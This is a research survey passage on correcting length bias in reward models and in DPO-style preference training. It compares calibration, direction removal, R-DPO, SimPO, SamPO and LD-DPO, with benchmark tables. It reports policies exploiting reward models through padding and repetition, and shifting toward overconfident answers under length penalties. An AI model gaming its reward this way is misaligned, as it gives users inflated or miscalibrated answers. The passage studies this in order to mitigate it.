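To estimate $b$, the method scores a large set of answers and fits a smooth curve of reward against length. For each answer, it fits a straight line through the answers closest in length, giving more weight to the nearest ones. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The corrected reward is the original reward minus the curve's value at that length. Suppose answers of about 100 words average 1.0 and answers of about 300 words average 1.8. A 300-word answer with a reward of 2.0 has a corrected reward of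 0.2, and a 100-word answer with a reward of 1.5 has a corrected reward of 0.5, so the shorter answer now ranks first.

Unlike a fixed penalty per token, a curve fitted to reward against length can capture a nonlinear relation. But like a length-controlled win rate, it also removes any extra reward for longer answers that is due to their better quality.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared calibration with a penalty of 0.001 points per character and with their own method, which adjusts neurons inside the reward model. They measured how closely each neuron's activity followed five features: length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and overlap with the wording of the prompt. They then fixed the neurons with the strongest correlations at their median values, so that their activity was the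 same for every answer. In FsfairX, the standard reward model that nearly always favoured bold text, this affected 1,900 neurons, or fewer than one in a thousand.

To test the corrections on policies, the team used each version of the reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained two language models on the resulting pairs with DPO. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2 with FsfairX as the reward model. Lengths are in characters.

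| Reward used to label the pairs | Llama-3-8B: length | Win rate | Length-controlled | Gemma-2-9B: length | Win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 1,968 | 32.1% | 26.1% | 1,507 | 40.2% | 48.4% |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 2,368 | 49.7% | 37.8% | 1,931 | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| With length penalty | 1,881 | 46.9% | 44.0% | 1,611 | 54.6% | 61.0% |
| With calibration | 1,929 | 47.1% | 43.1% | 1,522 | 51.3% | 60.6% |
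| With fixed neurons | 2,345 | 51.2% | 39.5% | 1,923 | 60.5% | 57.8% |

This experiment comes close to measuring how much of the gain remains after the reward is corrected. With calibration, both models wrote answers within 2% of their original length, so extra length can't explain their higher win rates. Calibration preserved 85% of the raw gain from the uncorrected reward for Llama and 61% for Gemma. Formatting did not increase either on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, where Gemma's answers averaged 14.8 bold markers before this training, 18.6 with the uncorrected reward and 14.2 with calibration. Tone and other features of style could still account for some of the remaining gain, but most of it came from something other than length or bold text.

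Shinoda and colleagues interpret the lower raw win rates as a drawback of penalties and calibration, and present their own method as avoiding this trade-off. With FsfairX, however, their method corrected almost nothing. The longer answer was chosen in 63.2% of the pairs labelled without correction and 63.4% of those labelled with fixed neurons, and the trained policies wrote almost as much as before. A weaker preference for length therefore can't explain why the policies' win rates rose by one to two points. With GRM, a smaller reward model in which the team fixed ten times as many neurons, the share of pairs in which the longer answer was chosen fell from 54.9% to 51.7%.

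Penalties and calibration both overcorrected. With either one, FsfairX chose the longer answer in only about 41% of pairs. On RM-Bench, calibration raised accuracy on hard pairs from 49.8% to 80.1% but cut accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 59.6%, leaving the overall score unchanged.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues argue that a curve fitted to answers from many prompts may not help when a reward model chooses among answers to one prompt, so they remove length from the model's internal state instead. Before scoring an answer, a reward model summarises the prompt and answer as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, $h$. The final layer multiplies these numbers by fixed weights $w$ and adds the results to get the score.

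To find the direction in which $h$ moves when an answer gets longer, the team took grade-school mathematics problems and a correct solution to each, averaging 171 words. A language model then rewrote each solution at greater length, to 477 words on average, without changing the result. The difference between the average $h$ of the long and short versions, scaled to length one, is the length direction $p$. The correction subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

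$$h' = h - (p^{\top} h)\,p$$

Because both solutions are correct, the direction should contain little information about correctness. The correction also requires no assumption about how reward varies with length, and it can remove a preference for either longer or shorter solutions. This matters because several of the five reward models in the study penalised the longer solutions. In an older model that favoured length, the correction reduced the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. In one of the newer models, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected after removing a penalty on long answers.

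Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues report that this is statistically no worse, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points, which is as large as the spread among the benchmark's top five reward models. The test therefore rules out a large loss of quality but not a modest one.

They did not train a policy. Their closest test was to select the best of 64 candidate answers per prompt, using a new length direction from AlpacaEval answers. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers improved for four of the five reward models. Calibration did worse on both measures. In mathematics, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. These improvements were small, but the correlations were already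 weak, so the correction had little bias to remove. Later work on both calibration and direction removal found that optimization pressure can shift from length to other features.

### Choosing the correction for each dataset

Calibration and direction removal require someone to decide in advance that length is the problem. *BiasReducer* tries to decide this from the data. Its basic operation is closely related to the one Fein and colleagues use. With a final layer that only multiplies and adds, removing a direction from $h$ gives the same scores as removing it from the weights:

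$$w^{\top}\big(h - (p^{\top}h)\,p\big) = \big(w - (w^{\top}p)\,p\big)^{\top} h$$

*BiasReducer* edits the weights, and differs in how it finds the directions and how far it moves along them. It first trains an encoder on ordinary preference pairs, with one output for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each output learns from natural differences between answers, such as differences in word count for length. Rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer then determine whether the length output should rise or fall. For each attribute, the method edits along the direction in which the reward model's internal state varies with that output.

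For each attribute, the method picks the edit strength that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a fixed limit. On a new dataset, it uses answers and rewards, but no preference labels, to rank the attributes by how strongly the rewards depend on them and by how much each edit would change the scores. The fuller of its two versions combines edits for several attributes.

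The table shows average accuracy over five reward models. The comparison method is further training with the procedure from *RRM*. JudgeBiasBench is a third benchmark designed to expose biases.

| Benchmark | Uncorrected | Further training with RRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

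The choice of direction mattered most. The single-edit version of the method gained 6 to 16 points on each benchmark with the standard directions, but about half a point with directions taken from the part of the encoder that reconstructs its input.

Any shift towards plainer answers, however large, raises a reward model's score on the hard pairs of RM-Bench and the votes in Arena-StyleConflict. Accuracy on RM-Bench's easy pairs would show an overcorrection, as it did for calibration.

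The policy results are more reassuring on this point. The team trained two small language models with GRPO, using the original and edited versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the answers for quality out of ten and for unnecessary verbosity, where lower is better.

| Policy and reward | Quality | Verbosity | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 274 |
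| Trained on original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 331 |
| Trained on edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 301 |
| Trained on original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 318 |
| Trained on edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 291 |

Qwen's answers grew by 57 words and hardly improved with the original reward, but grew by only 11 words and improved by 0.29 points with the edited one. Llama improved by the same amount with either reward, but with the edited one its answers became shorter than before training. The correction did not lower quality for either model, as scored by one AI judge. The Mistral reward model was the most biased of the five on Arena-StyleConflict, where the edit raised its accuracy from 20.3% to 56.1%. Correcting a less biased reward model would probably help less.

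## Building length control into preference optimization

A corrected reward model helps DPO only if it labels the preference pairs. When the labels come from people or an AI judge, length control has to go into the DPO loss itself. Researchers have done this either by penalizing the policy for every token or by changing how the loss combines the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens.

### A price per token

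Park and colleagues took the objective that DPO solves and subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ for each token in the answer:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The exact solution has the same form as in ordinary DPO, with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r(x,y)$. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha |y| + \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

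The term with $Z(x)$ cancels as before when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The resulting loss is known as R-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's lead in implicit reward. The plus sign may look wrong for a penalty. But $r$ is the raters' reward, including whatever they like about length, and the loss attributes $\alpha$ points per token to length. The policy only has to learn the rest. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and $\alpha$ is 0.01, length already explains one point of its lead.

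If the chosen answer leads the rejected one by 0.5 points, plain DPO gives the pair a weight of $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.38. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the weight falls to $\sigma(-1.5)$, or 0.18, if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, and rises to $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, if it is 100 tokens shorter. The penalty changes only this weight, so when the chosen answer is longer, training still pushes up the probability of every token in it, but less strongly.

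A penalty of 0.01 per token is large compared with the length bias in most data. On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.23 points. If the answers in such pairs differed by 100 tokens, R-DPO would penalize the longer one by 1 point, more than four times that advantage, and the loss would be lowest when the implicit reward put the longer answer 0.77 points behind.

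The votes alone don't determine the right length penalty, as *BA-DPO* shows. It replaces the fixed penalty with a learned bias term for each annotator, which applies when one answer is, for example, at least 1.5 times as long as the other. The votes determine how the annotators' biases differ from one another, but not their overall level. If every annotator's bias rises by the same amount and the policy's own preference for long answers falls to match, the predicted votes don't change. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the annotators' shared preference for long answers counts as bias. By default, *BA-DPO* aims to keep the rate of long answers at the reference model's level. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, it removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality.

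Park and colleagues tested R-DPO with their 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 compared 256 of the model's answers with the preferred answers in the data. The length penalty made answers much shorter than plain DPO's. Win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but both changes were within the margin of error. R-DPO therefore kept the quality of plain DPO, as judged by GPT-4 alone, which tends to favour longer answers.

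The paper's larger gains, close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, come from comparing models at equal answer length. The plain DPO models in that comparison wrote short answers because a high $\beta$ of 0.5 kept them close to the SFT model. So a per-token length penalty is a better way to keep answers short than a strong KL penalty, but these figures don't show that R-DPO beats plain DPO at its usual settings.

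R-DPO compares more favourably with plain DPO when training is longer. After two passes through the dialogue data, the R-DPO model had a higher win rate than the plain DPO model, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Plain DPO's win rate had peaked early, while R-DPO's kept improving. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO exploits length quickly and then fails to learn subtler features. Even with the penalty, however, the implicit reward remained correlated with length on the policies' own answers at every value of $\alpha$ tested.

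### The penalty over several rounds

Length can grow faster when the policy writes its own training answers, because each round starts from the longer answers of the last. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter OpenChat model for three rounds. The first round used existing answers. In the other two, the policy wrote two answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the better one, and the loss included a length penalty with $\alpha$ set to 0.02.

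Without the penalty, answers averaged about 5,600 characters after the third round, and some contained meaningless repetition. With it, they averaged 2,045. The penalty lowered the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 57.6% to 50.3% but raised the length-controlled win rate from 45.5% to 50.5%. Scores also improved on two benchmarks that do not correct for length, from 6.41 to 7.02 on MT-Bench and from 18.1% to 20.7% on Arena-Hard. The penalty therefore seems to have removed text that made the answers worse. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third, but there is no figure without it for comparison, so its effect on mathematics is unknown.

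The penalty can also be applied when labelling preference pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses a trained policy's implicit reward to rank new answers for the next round of training. Without correction, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. With a length penalty at $\alpha = 0.023$, they were 21 characters shorter. Equalising the average lengths is a convenient way to set $\alpha$, although it assumes longer answers are no better on average.

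A length penalty sometimes has little effect. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) added R-DPO to iterative DPO, and its best setting shortened answers by only 6%, from 1,709 to 1,613. The AlpacaEval score barely changed (13.13 to 13.07), and the MT-Bench score rose from 6.53 to 6.80.

### Changing how tokens add up

R-DPO leaves DPO's sum over tokens in place, while SimPO, SamPO and LD-DPO change it.

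SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, replaces it with an average and drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO's reward is $\beta$ times the average log probability per token. Meng and colleagues chose it because a model generates text from its own probabilities, without the reference model. Among training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the rejected answer had the higher average log probability in almost half.

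The margin $\gamma$ sets the target for the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 2 and average log probabilities of −0.9 for the chosen answer and −1.2 for the rejected one, the lead is $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. Without a margin, the pair's weight would be $\sigma(-0.6)$, or 0.35. With $\gamma$ at 1, it is $\sigma(0.4)$, or 0.60, so the pair still strongly influences training even though the model already ranks it correctly.

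Dividing an answer's score by its length lowers the result when added tokens score below the answer's existing average, while a length penalty subtracts the same $\alpha$ for every token in every answer. Suppose each token of a 100-token answer adds 0.02 to its score. Another 100 tokens that add 0.02 each leave the average unchanged, but if they add only 0.01 each, the average falls to 0.015. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, describe division as equivalent to a penalty whose $\alpha$ may vary with the prompt.

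Division can also favour padding. A score of −2 over 100 tokens averages −0.02, and adding 100 tokens that score zero raises the average to −0.01. Log probabilities are never positive, so easily predicted filler can raise an answer's reward in SimPO. On held-out answers, the average log probability under a SimPO model still had a rank correlation of 0.34 with length, compared with 0.59 under DPO and 0.82 under SimPO without the division.

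SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, keeps the reference model and compares equal numbers of tokens. If $m$ is the length of the shorter answer, it draws $m$ tokens at random from each answer and adds up only their log ratios:

$$\Delta_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t})} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t})}, \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = m$$

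In the earlier example, where DPO gave a 100-token answer a reward of 0.2 and a 300-token answer 0.6, SamPO gives both 0.2.

Averaged over many random draws, SamPO's reward for an answer is its mean log ratio times $\beta m$, where $m$ is the length of the shorter answer, so the method is similar to dividing by length. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging over all tokens and rescaling by the mean length of the two answers. With the Tulu 2 model, this gave shorter answers than sampling (283 tokens against 339) but a lower raw win rate (9.2% against 11.8%). They think averaging loses useful variation between tokens. The scale may matter too, since multiplying by the shorter length instead of the mean length gives less influence to pairs with very unequal lengths.

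LD-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues, counts the extra tokens of the longer answer at a reduced weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\log \hat{\pi}_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t) + \lambda \sum_{t=m+1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is plain DPO, and at $\lambda = 0$ the loss ignores everything beyond the length of the shorter answer. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and the same weighting applied to the reference model, the 300-token answer in the example counts as 200 tokens and has a reward of 0.4. The rationale for keeping part of the extra text's weight is that it carries some real content. But the discount depends only on position, so it can also reduce the weight of a long solution's result, which often comes at the end.

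### Win rates and lengths against plain DPO

Win rates from different papers are hard to compare. Before any further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% in Lu and colleagues' tests, 26.0% in Meng and colleagues' and 38.3% in Liu, Bai and colleagues'. Each row of the table therefore comes from one paper and uses the same starting model and preference data for every method. "Base" models are those the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, and "Instruct" and "Chat" models are assistants released by their developers.

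Each cell gives the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate and the mean length. Lengths are in characters for Meng and colleagues and in tokens for the others. Liu, Bai and colleagues report no raw win rates.

| Study and model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral-Base | 12.5 / 15.1 / 1,477 | 12.8 / 17.4 / 1,335 | 20.8 / 21.5 / 1,868 | – | – |
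| Same study, Mistral-Instruct | 24.9 / 26.8 / 1,808 | 24.5 / 27.3 / 1,784 | 34.8 / 32.1 / 2,193 | – | – |
| Same study, Llama-3-Base | 15.5 / 18.2 / 1,585 | 14.4 / 17.6 / 1,529 | 20.3 / 22.0 / 1,795 | – | – |
| Same study, Llama-3-Instruct | 37.9 / 40.3 / 1,883 | 37.8 / 41.1 / 1,854 | 40.5 / 44.7 / 1,825 | – | – |
| Same study, Llama-3-Instruct with labels from a stronger reward model | 47.5 / 48.2 / 2,000 | 45.8 / 48.0 / 1,933 | 47.5 / 53.7 / 1,777 | – | – |
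| Lu and colleagues, Tulu 2 13B | 10.7 / 15.0 / 372 | 7.5 / 13.4 / 250 | 5.2 / 7.8 / 336 | 11.8 / 17.6 / 339 | – |
| Same study, Llama-3-Instruct | 23.3 / 23.2 / 422 | 24.0 / 27.4 / 377 | 26.8 / 31.3 / 375 | 29.0 / 32.0 / 375 | – |
| Liu, Bai and colleagues, Llama-2-13B-Chat | – / 25.5 / 487 | – / 26.3 / 461 | – / 26.4 / 471 | – / 26.1 / 484 | – / 28.2 / 449 |
| Same study, Llama-3-Instruct | – / 40.2 / 393 | – / 41.1 / 318 | – / 39.1 / 374 | – / 40.8 / 368 | – / 44.0 / 308 |
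| Same study, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | – / 35.6 / 437 | – / 38.9 / 365 | – / 35.1 / 430 | – / 37.1 / 399 | – / 40.9 / 356 |

R-DPO mostly kept judged quality when it shortened answers a little. In Meng and colleagues' five settings, it cut length by 1% to 10% and changed the raw win rate by less than two points. With Tulu 2, it cut length by a third and lost about three points of raw win rate, although the average on five tests with known answers hardly changed (52.6 against 52.8). R-DPO may be weak at mathematics. On GSM8K, it scored below plain DPO in three of the four settings with the original labels. With Llama-3-Instruct, it scored 43.9%, compared with 49.8% for DPO and 68.7% for the model before preference training.

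The effect of R-DPO also varies between implementations. Park and colleagues' version shortened answers substantially on Anthropic's dialogues, but Lu and colleagues' version averaged 246 tokens on them, compared with 250 for plain DPO. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) combines DPO with a method for debiasing reward models and reports a higher win rate and better length control than either plain DPO or R-DPO.

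In three of Meng and colleagues' settings, SimPO's answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's, even though SimPO is often described as a form of length control. Its length-controlled win rate was still about four to six points higher, so it improved something besides length. The improvement could include layout, which the length-controlled win rate doesn't adjust for. In a published example about how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation, the DPO model gave a flat list of six points, while the SimPO model grouped its points under headings with nested bullets.

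In the setting with a stronger reward model, SimPO matched DPO's raw win rate with answers 11% shorter, the clearest case of shorter answers with no loss of judged quality. There is also some human evidence. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena after SimPO training, but the leaderboard had no DPO version for comparison.

SimPO can also fail badly. With Tulu 2, its raw win rate was half of DPO's. On Anthropic's dialogues, Lu and colleagues found that a SimPO model's answers averaged only 15 tokens. Where the preferred answer in the data was "I'll give you the links", the model wrote "Sure!". With GPT-4 as the judge, it still won 79% of comparisons with the SFT model, but on Reddit summaries it won only 33%. A judge that usually favours longer answers can evidently favour very short ones too, so a high win rate for short answers doesn't guarantee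 that they keep the useful content.

SamPO maintained overall quality for both of Lu and colleagues' models in the table. Its raw win rates were higher than DPO's, with answers about 10% shorter. Its average across the five tests was also higher, at 53.0 against DPO's 52.8 with Tulu 2 and 64.2 against 62.8 with Llama-3-Instruct. With Tulu 2, however, it scored below DPO on three of the five tests, including GSM8K (41.6% against 43.4%). On Reddit summaries, SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, averaging 70 tokens against 54.

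Lu and colleagues also had thirty annotators mark a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers as acceptable or incorrect in reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play. The average share of acceptable answers was 70.0% for the SFT model, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. On logical reasoning, SamPO scored 83.6% and DPO 73.3%. This is among the better evidence for any of these methods, because the annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable instead of choosing between two answers.

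LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in all six of Liu, Bai and colleagues' settings, three of which are in the table. The AlpacaEval results don't include raw win rates, so they don't show whether the judge liked the shorter answers as much before the length correction. Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, so they allow that comparison. With Llama-3-Instruct, LD-DPO scored 28.0% with 485 tokens and DPO scored 27.6% with 560, so LD-DPO shortened answers without losing quality on that benchmark.

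### Ablations, tuning and independent tests

Removing the division by length from SimPO lowered its length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% with Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% with Mistral-Instruct. The Mistral-Base answers became 26% longer, and Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in the output. But the Mistral-Instruct answers became 6% shorter on AlpacaEval, so the drop in that model's win rate can't be due to length alone. Setting the margin to zero lowered the win rates less, to 16.8% with Mistral-Base and 30.9% with Mistral-Instruct.

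Adding the same division to ordinary DPO helped only one of the two models. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% with Mistral-Base but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% with Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the preference data. Chosen answers tended to be longer than rejected ones in the Mistral-Base data, but the two were about equally long in the Mistral-Instruct data, so there was little length bias to correct.

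Zhao and colleagues tested the division independently of the SimPO team, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and labels from ArmoRM. Adding it to DPO cut the average answer from 2,169 to 1,942 characters. The raw win rate was nearly unchanged (42.3% and 42.4%), while the length-controlled rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the raw win rate was 58.0% before and 58.9% after. In this setting, answers became about a tenth shorter without lowering the win rate under either judge.

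Their comparison of SimPO with DPO depends on how long each model trains:

| Training | DPO: raw / controlled / length | SimPO: raw / controlled / length |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 37.4 / 38.0 / 1,989 | 41.2 / 48.0 / 1,730 |
| Three passes, with further tuning | 43.9 / 43.7 / 2,284 | 44.6 / 48.4 / 1,843 |

SimPO's lead in raw win rate fell from nearly four points to less than one, which is within the margin of error, but its answers were still 19% shorter. In this experiment, much of SimPO's apparent advantage in quality came from comparing it with a DPO model that had not finished improving.

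All of these methods need tuning, and the best settings do not carry over reliably from one setup to another. When Meng and colleagues switched to the stronger reward model, they raised SimPO's $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10 and its margin from 1.4 to 3. LD-DPO's best weight for extra tokens was 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama-3-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For Llama-3-Instruct, answers became much shorter as the weight fell from 1 to 0.5. Below 0.5, their length changed little and the scores got worse. Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten weights for LD-DPO but list a single setting for each rival method, so part of LD-DPO's lead may come from better tuning.

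They also applied the reduced weight to only one side of each pair. With Llama-3-Instruct, responses averaged 352 tokens when only the chosen answers got the reduced weight and 351 when only the rejected answers did, compared with 308 when both did and 393 with plain DPO. This supports the account that pairs contribute to the lengthening whether the shorter or the longer answer wins.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that a loss without a reference model, like SimPO's, follows from a reinforcement learning objective that rewards randomness in the policy's output instead of penalising KL divergence. SimPO's division by length and its margin are practical fixes that do not follow from that objective, but without the division the loss is prone to severe length exploitation.

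Çağatan and Akgün used this objective, with length normalisation in the randomness term, for online training on Reddit summaries, and the policies often over-optimised the reward model. No version of their 2.8-billion-parameter policy beat the SFT model, while training with a KL penalty remained stable at a higher learning rate. SimPO may therefore rely on its fixed set of preference pairs for some of the stability that a reference model would provide.

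### Length as part of the request

A single $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ applies to every prompt, whatever length the user wants. Another approach is to train the model to follow length instructions from the user. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) is an early example.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (ICLR 2026), combine this with correcting length bias. They point out that models are sensitive enough to length for it to strongly affect what they learn from preference training, yet fine-tuned models consistently struggle to follow explicit instructions about it. Their response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model trains on an augmented dataset to separate people's preferences about an answer's meaning from the prompt's length requirements. One version trains a reward model (Rc-RM) and another trains the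 policy directly (Rc-DPO). They report that both reduce length bias and improve adherence to length instructions across several models and datasets.

If a user asks for at most 50 words, a 200-word answer fails however informative it is, and a program can check this by counting words. The approach's success can therefore be measured without depending on a judge's preference for length. It helps less with the many prompts that don't mention length, where the model still has to infer how much the user wants to read.

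## When length correction overshoots or moves the bias

A length correction can overshoot and make answers shorter than readers want. It can also shorten answers but move the bias, if the policy makes up the lost reward through another feature that the reward model overrates, such as a confident tone.

### Reward models that penalise longer answers

Some recent reward models penalise length even without length correction. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct solution, a wrong solution of about the same length, and a correct solution padded to nearly three times the length. A reward model unaffected by length would rank the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether the correct solution was concise or padded.

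The oldest of the five, a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at ranking concise correct solutions above wrong ones. It usually ranked correct solutions higher when they were padded, so it was mostly responding to length. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded, and sometimes gave a concise wrong solution the higher score. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can reverse the bias.

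A reward model can reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct solutions, but it should not rank a wrong solution above a correct one. The newer models do not penalise length everywhere, though. Lamparth and colleagues sampled 64 ordinary solutions to each problem from a small Llama model, and the four newer models' rewards for these solutions had almost no correlation with length (between −0.02 and +0.03). On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, three of the four slightly favoured longer answers. The penalty may therefore apply mainly to solutions much longer than a problem needs. If so, a correction that simply added reward for length could worsen the bias on ordinary answers.

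### Removing length that readers wanted

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested three length corrections on WebGPT with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model: length-balanced data, ODIN's reward model with a separate length output, and the paper's own adaptive method. The table shows errors separately for pairs where people chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one.

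| Reward model | Correlation of reward with length | Errors, longer answer chosen | Errors, shorter answer chosen | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| Length-balanced data | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.1% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 63.2% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which the longer answer won "length-sensitive" and treat the doubled error rate as a sign of overcorrection. The name is misleading because the split depends only on which answer won, not on whether the question called for a long one. Any reward model that stops favouring length will make more errors on these pairs, even if the votes for longer answers were mistakes. Both existing corrections made more errors when the longer answer had won than when the shorter one had, which is a better sign of overshooting, but by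 that measure they overshot only slightly.

The policies trained with PPO give clearer evidence. The SFT model's answers averaged 198 tokens, and training on the standard reward model lengthened them to 261. With length-balanced data, they averaged 125 tokens. When GPT-4o compared these answers with the standard policy's, it preferred the shorter ones 25% of the time and the standard policy's 45% of the time. That correction went too far, although GPT-4o may favour longer answers. ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens, a fifth fewer than the standard policy. It won 28% of its comparisons with the standard policy and lost 31%, so its answers were judged almost as good.

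The adaptive method keeps ODIN's length reward $r_L$ instead of discarding it, and adds a third output that reads only the prompt $x$ and sets a weight $w(x)$ for length:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

Its policy averaged 228 tokens, winning 37% of comparisons with the standard policy and losing 28%. This supports adjusting the weight given to length according to the prompt, but the reward model was slightly more accurate than the standard one with only this base model, and slightly less accurate with two others.

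The same correction can also overshoot on one model and do little on another. ODIN reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.44 to −0.13 with a Llama 3 base model, but only from 0.27 to 0.23 with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for a moved bias, which they call reward bias substitution, by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. They used a Skywork reward model, one of the five that Fein and colleagues had tested, and subtracted a penalty for each of an answer's $n$ tokens:

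$$R' = R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each value, with different random seeds. They tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 short factual questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, each model wrote its own answer and stated the probability that the answer was correct.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
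|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

In the control runs, which had no penalty, training barely changed accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the later changes, not GRPO itself. The stable MMLU scores suggest that the models had no general loss of ability.

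Lamparth and colleagues propose that the models shortened their answers and expressed more confidence instead. A length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they take up tokens, and reward models already score them poorly. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer expressed with doubt.

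This mechanism explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because leaving out "I think" does not make a correct answer wrong. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19, of which 0.15 came from lower accuracy and 0.04 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. They also did not measure whether the penalised models declined to answer more often, though they consider that unlikely.

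Another possible explanation is that the penalty outweighed the reward model's score. At $\lambda = 8$, a 50-token difference between two answers is worth four points. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, so a large penalty leaves less weight for everything else the reward model measures. In that case, overcorrection would have caused the loss of accuracy, rather than a shift in the bias.

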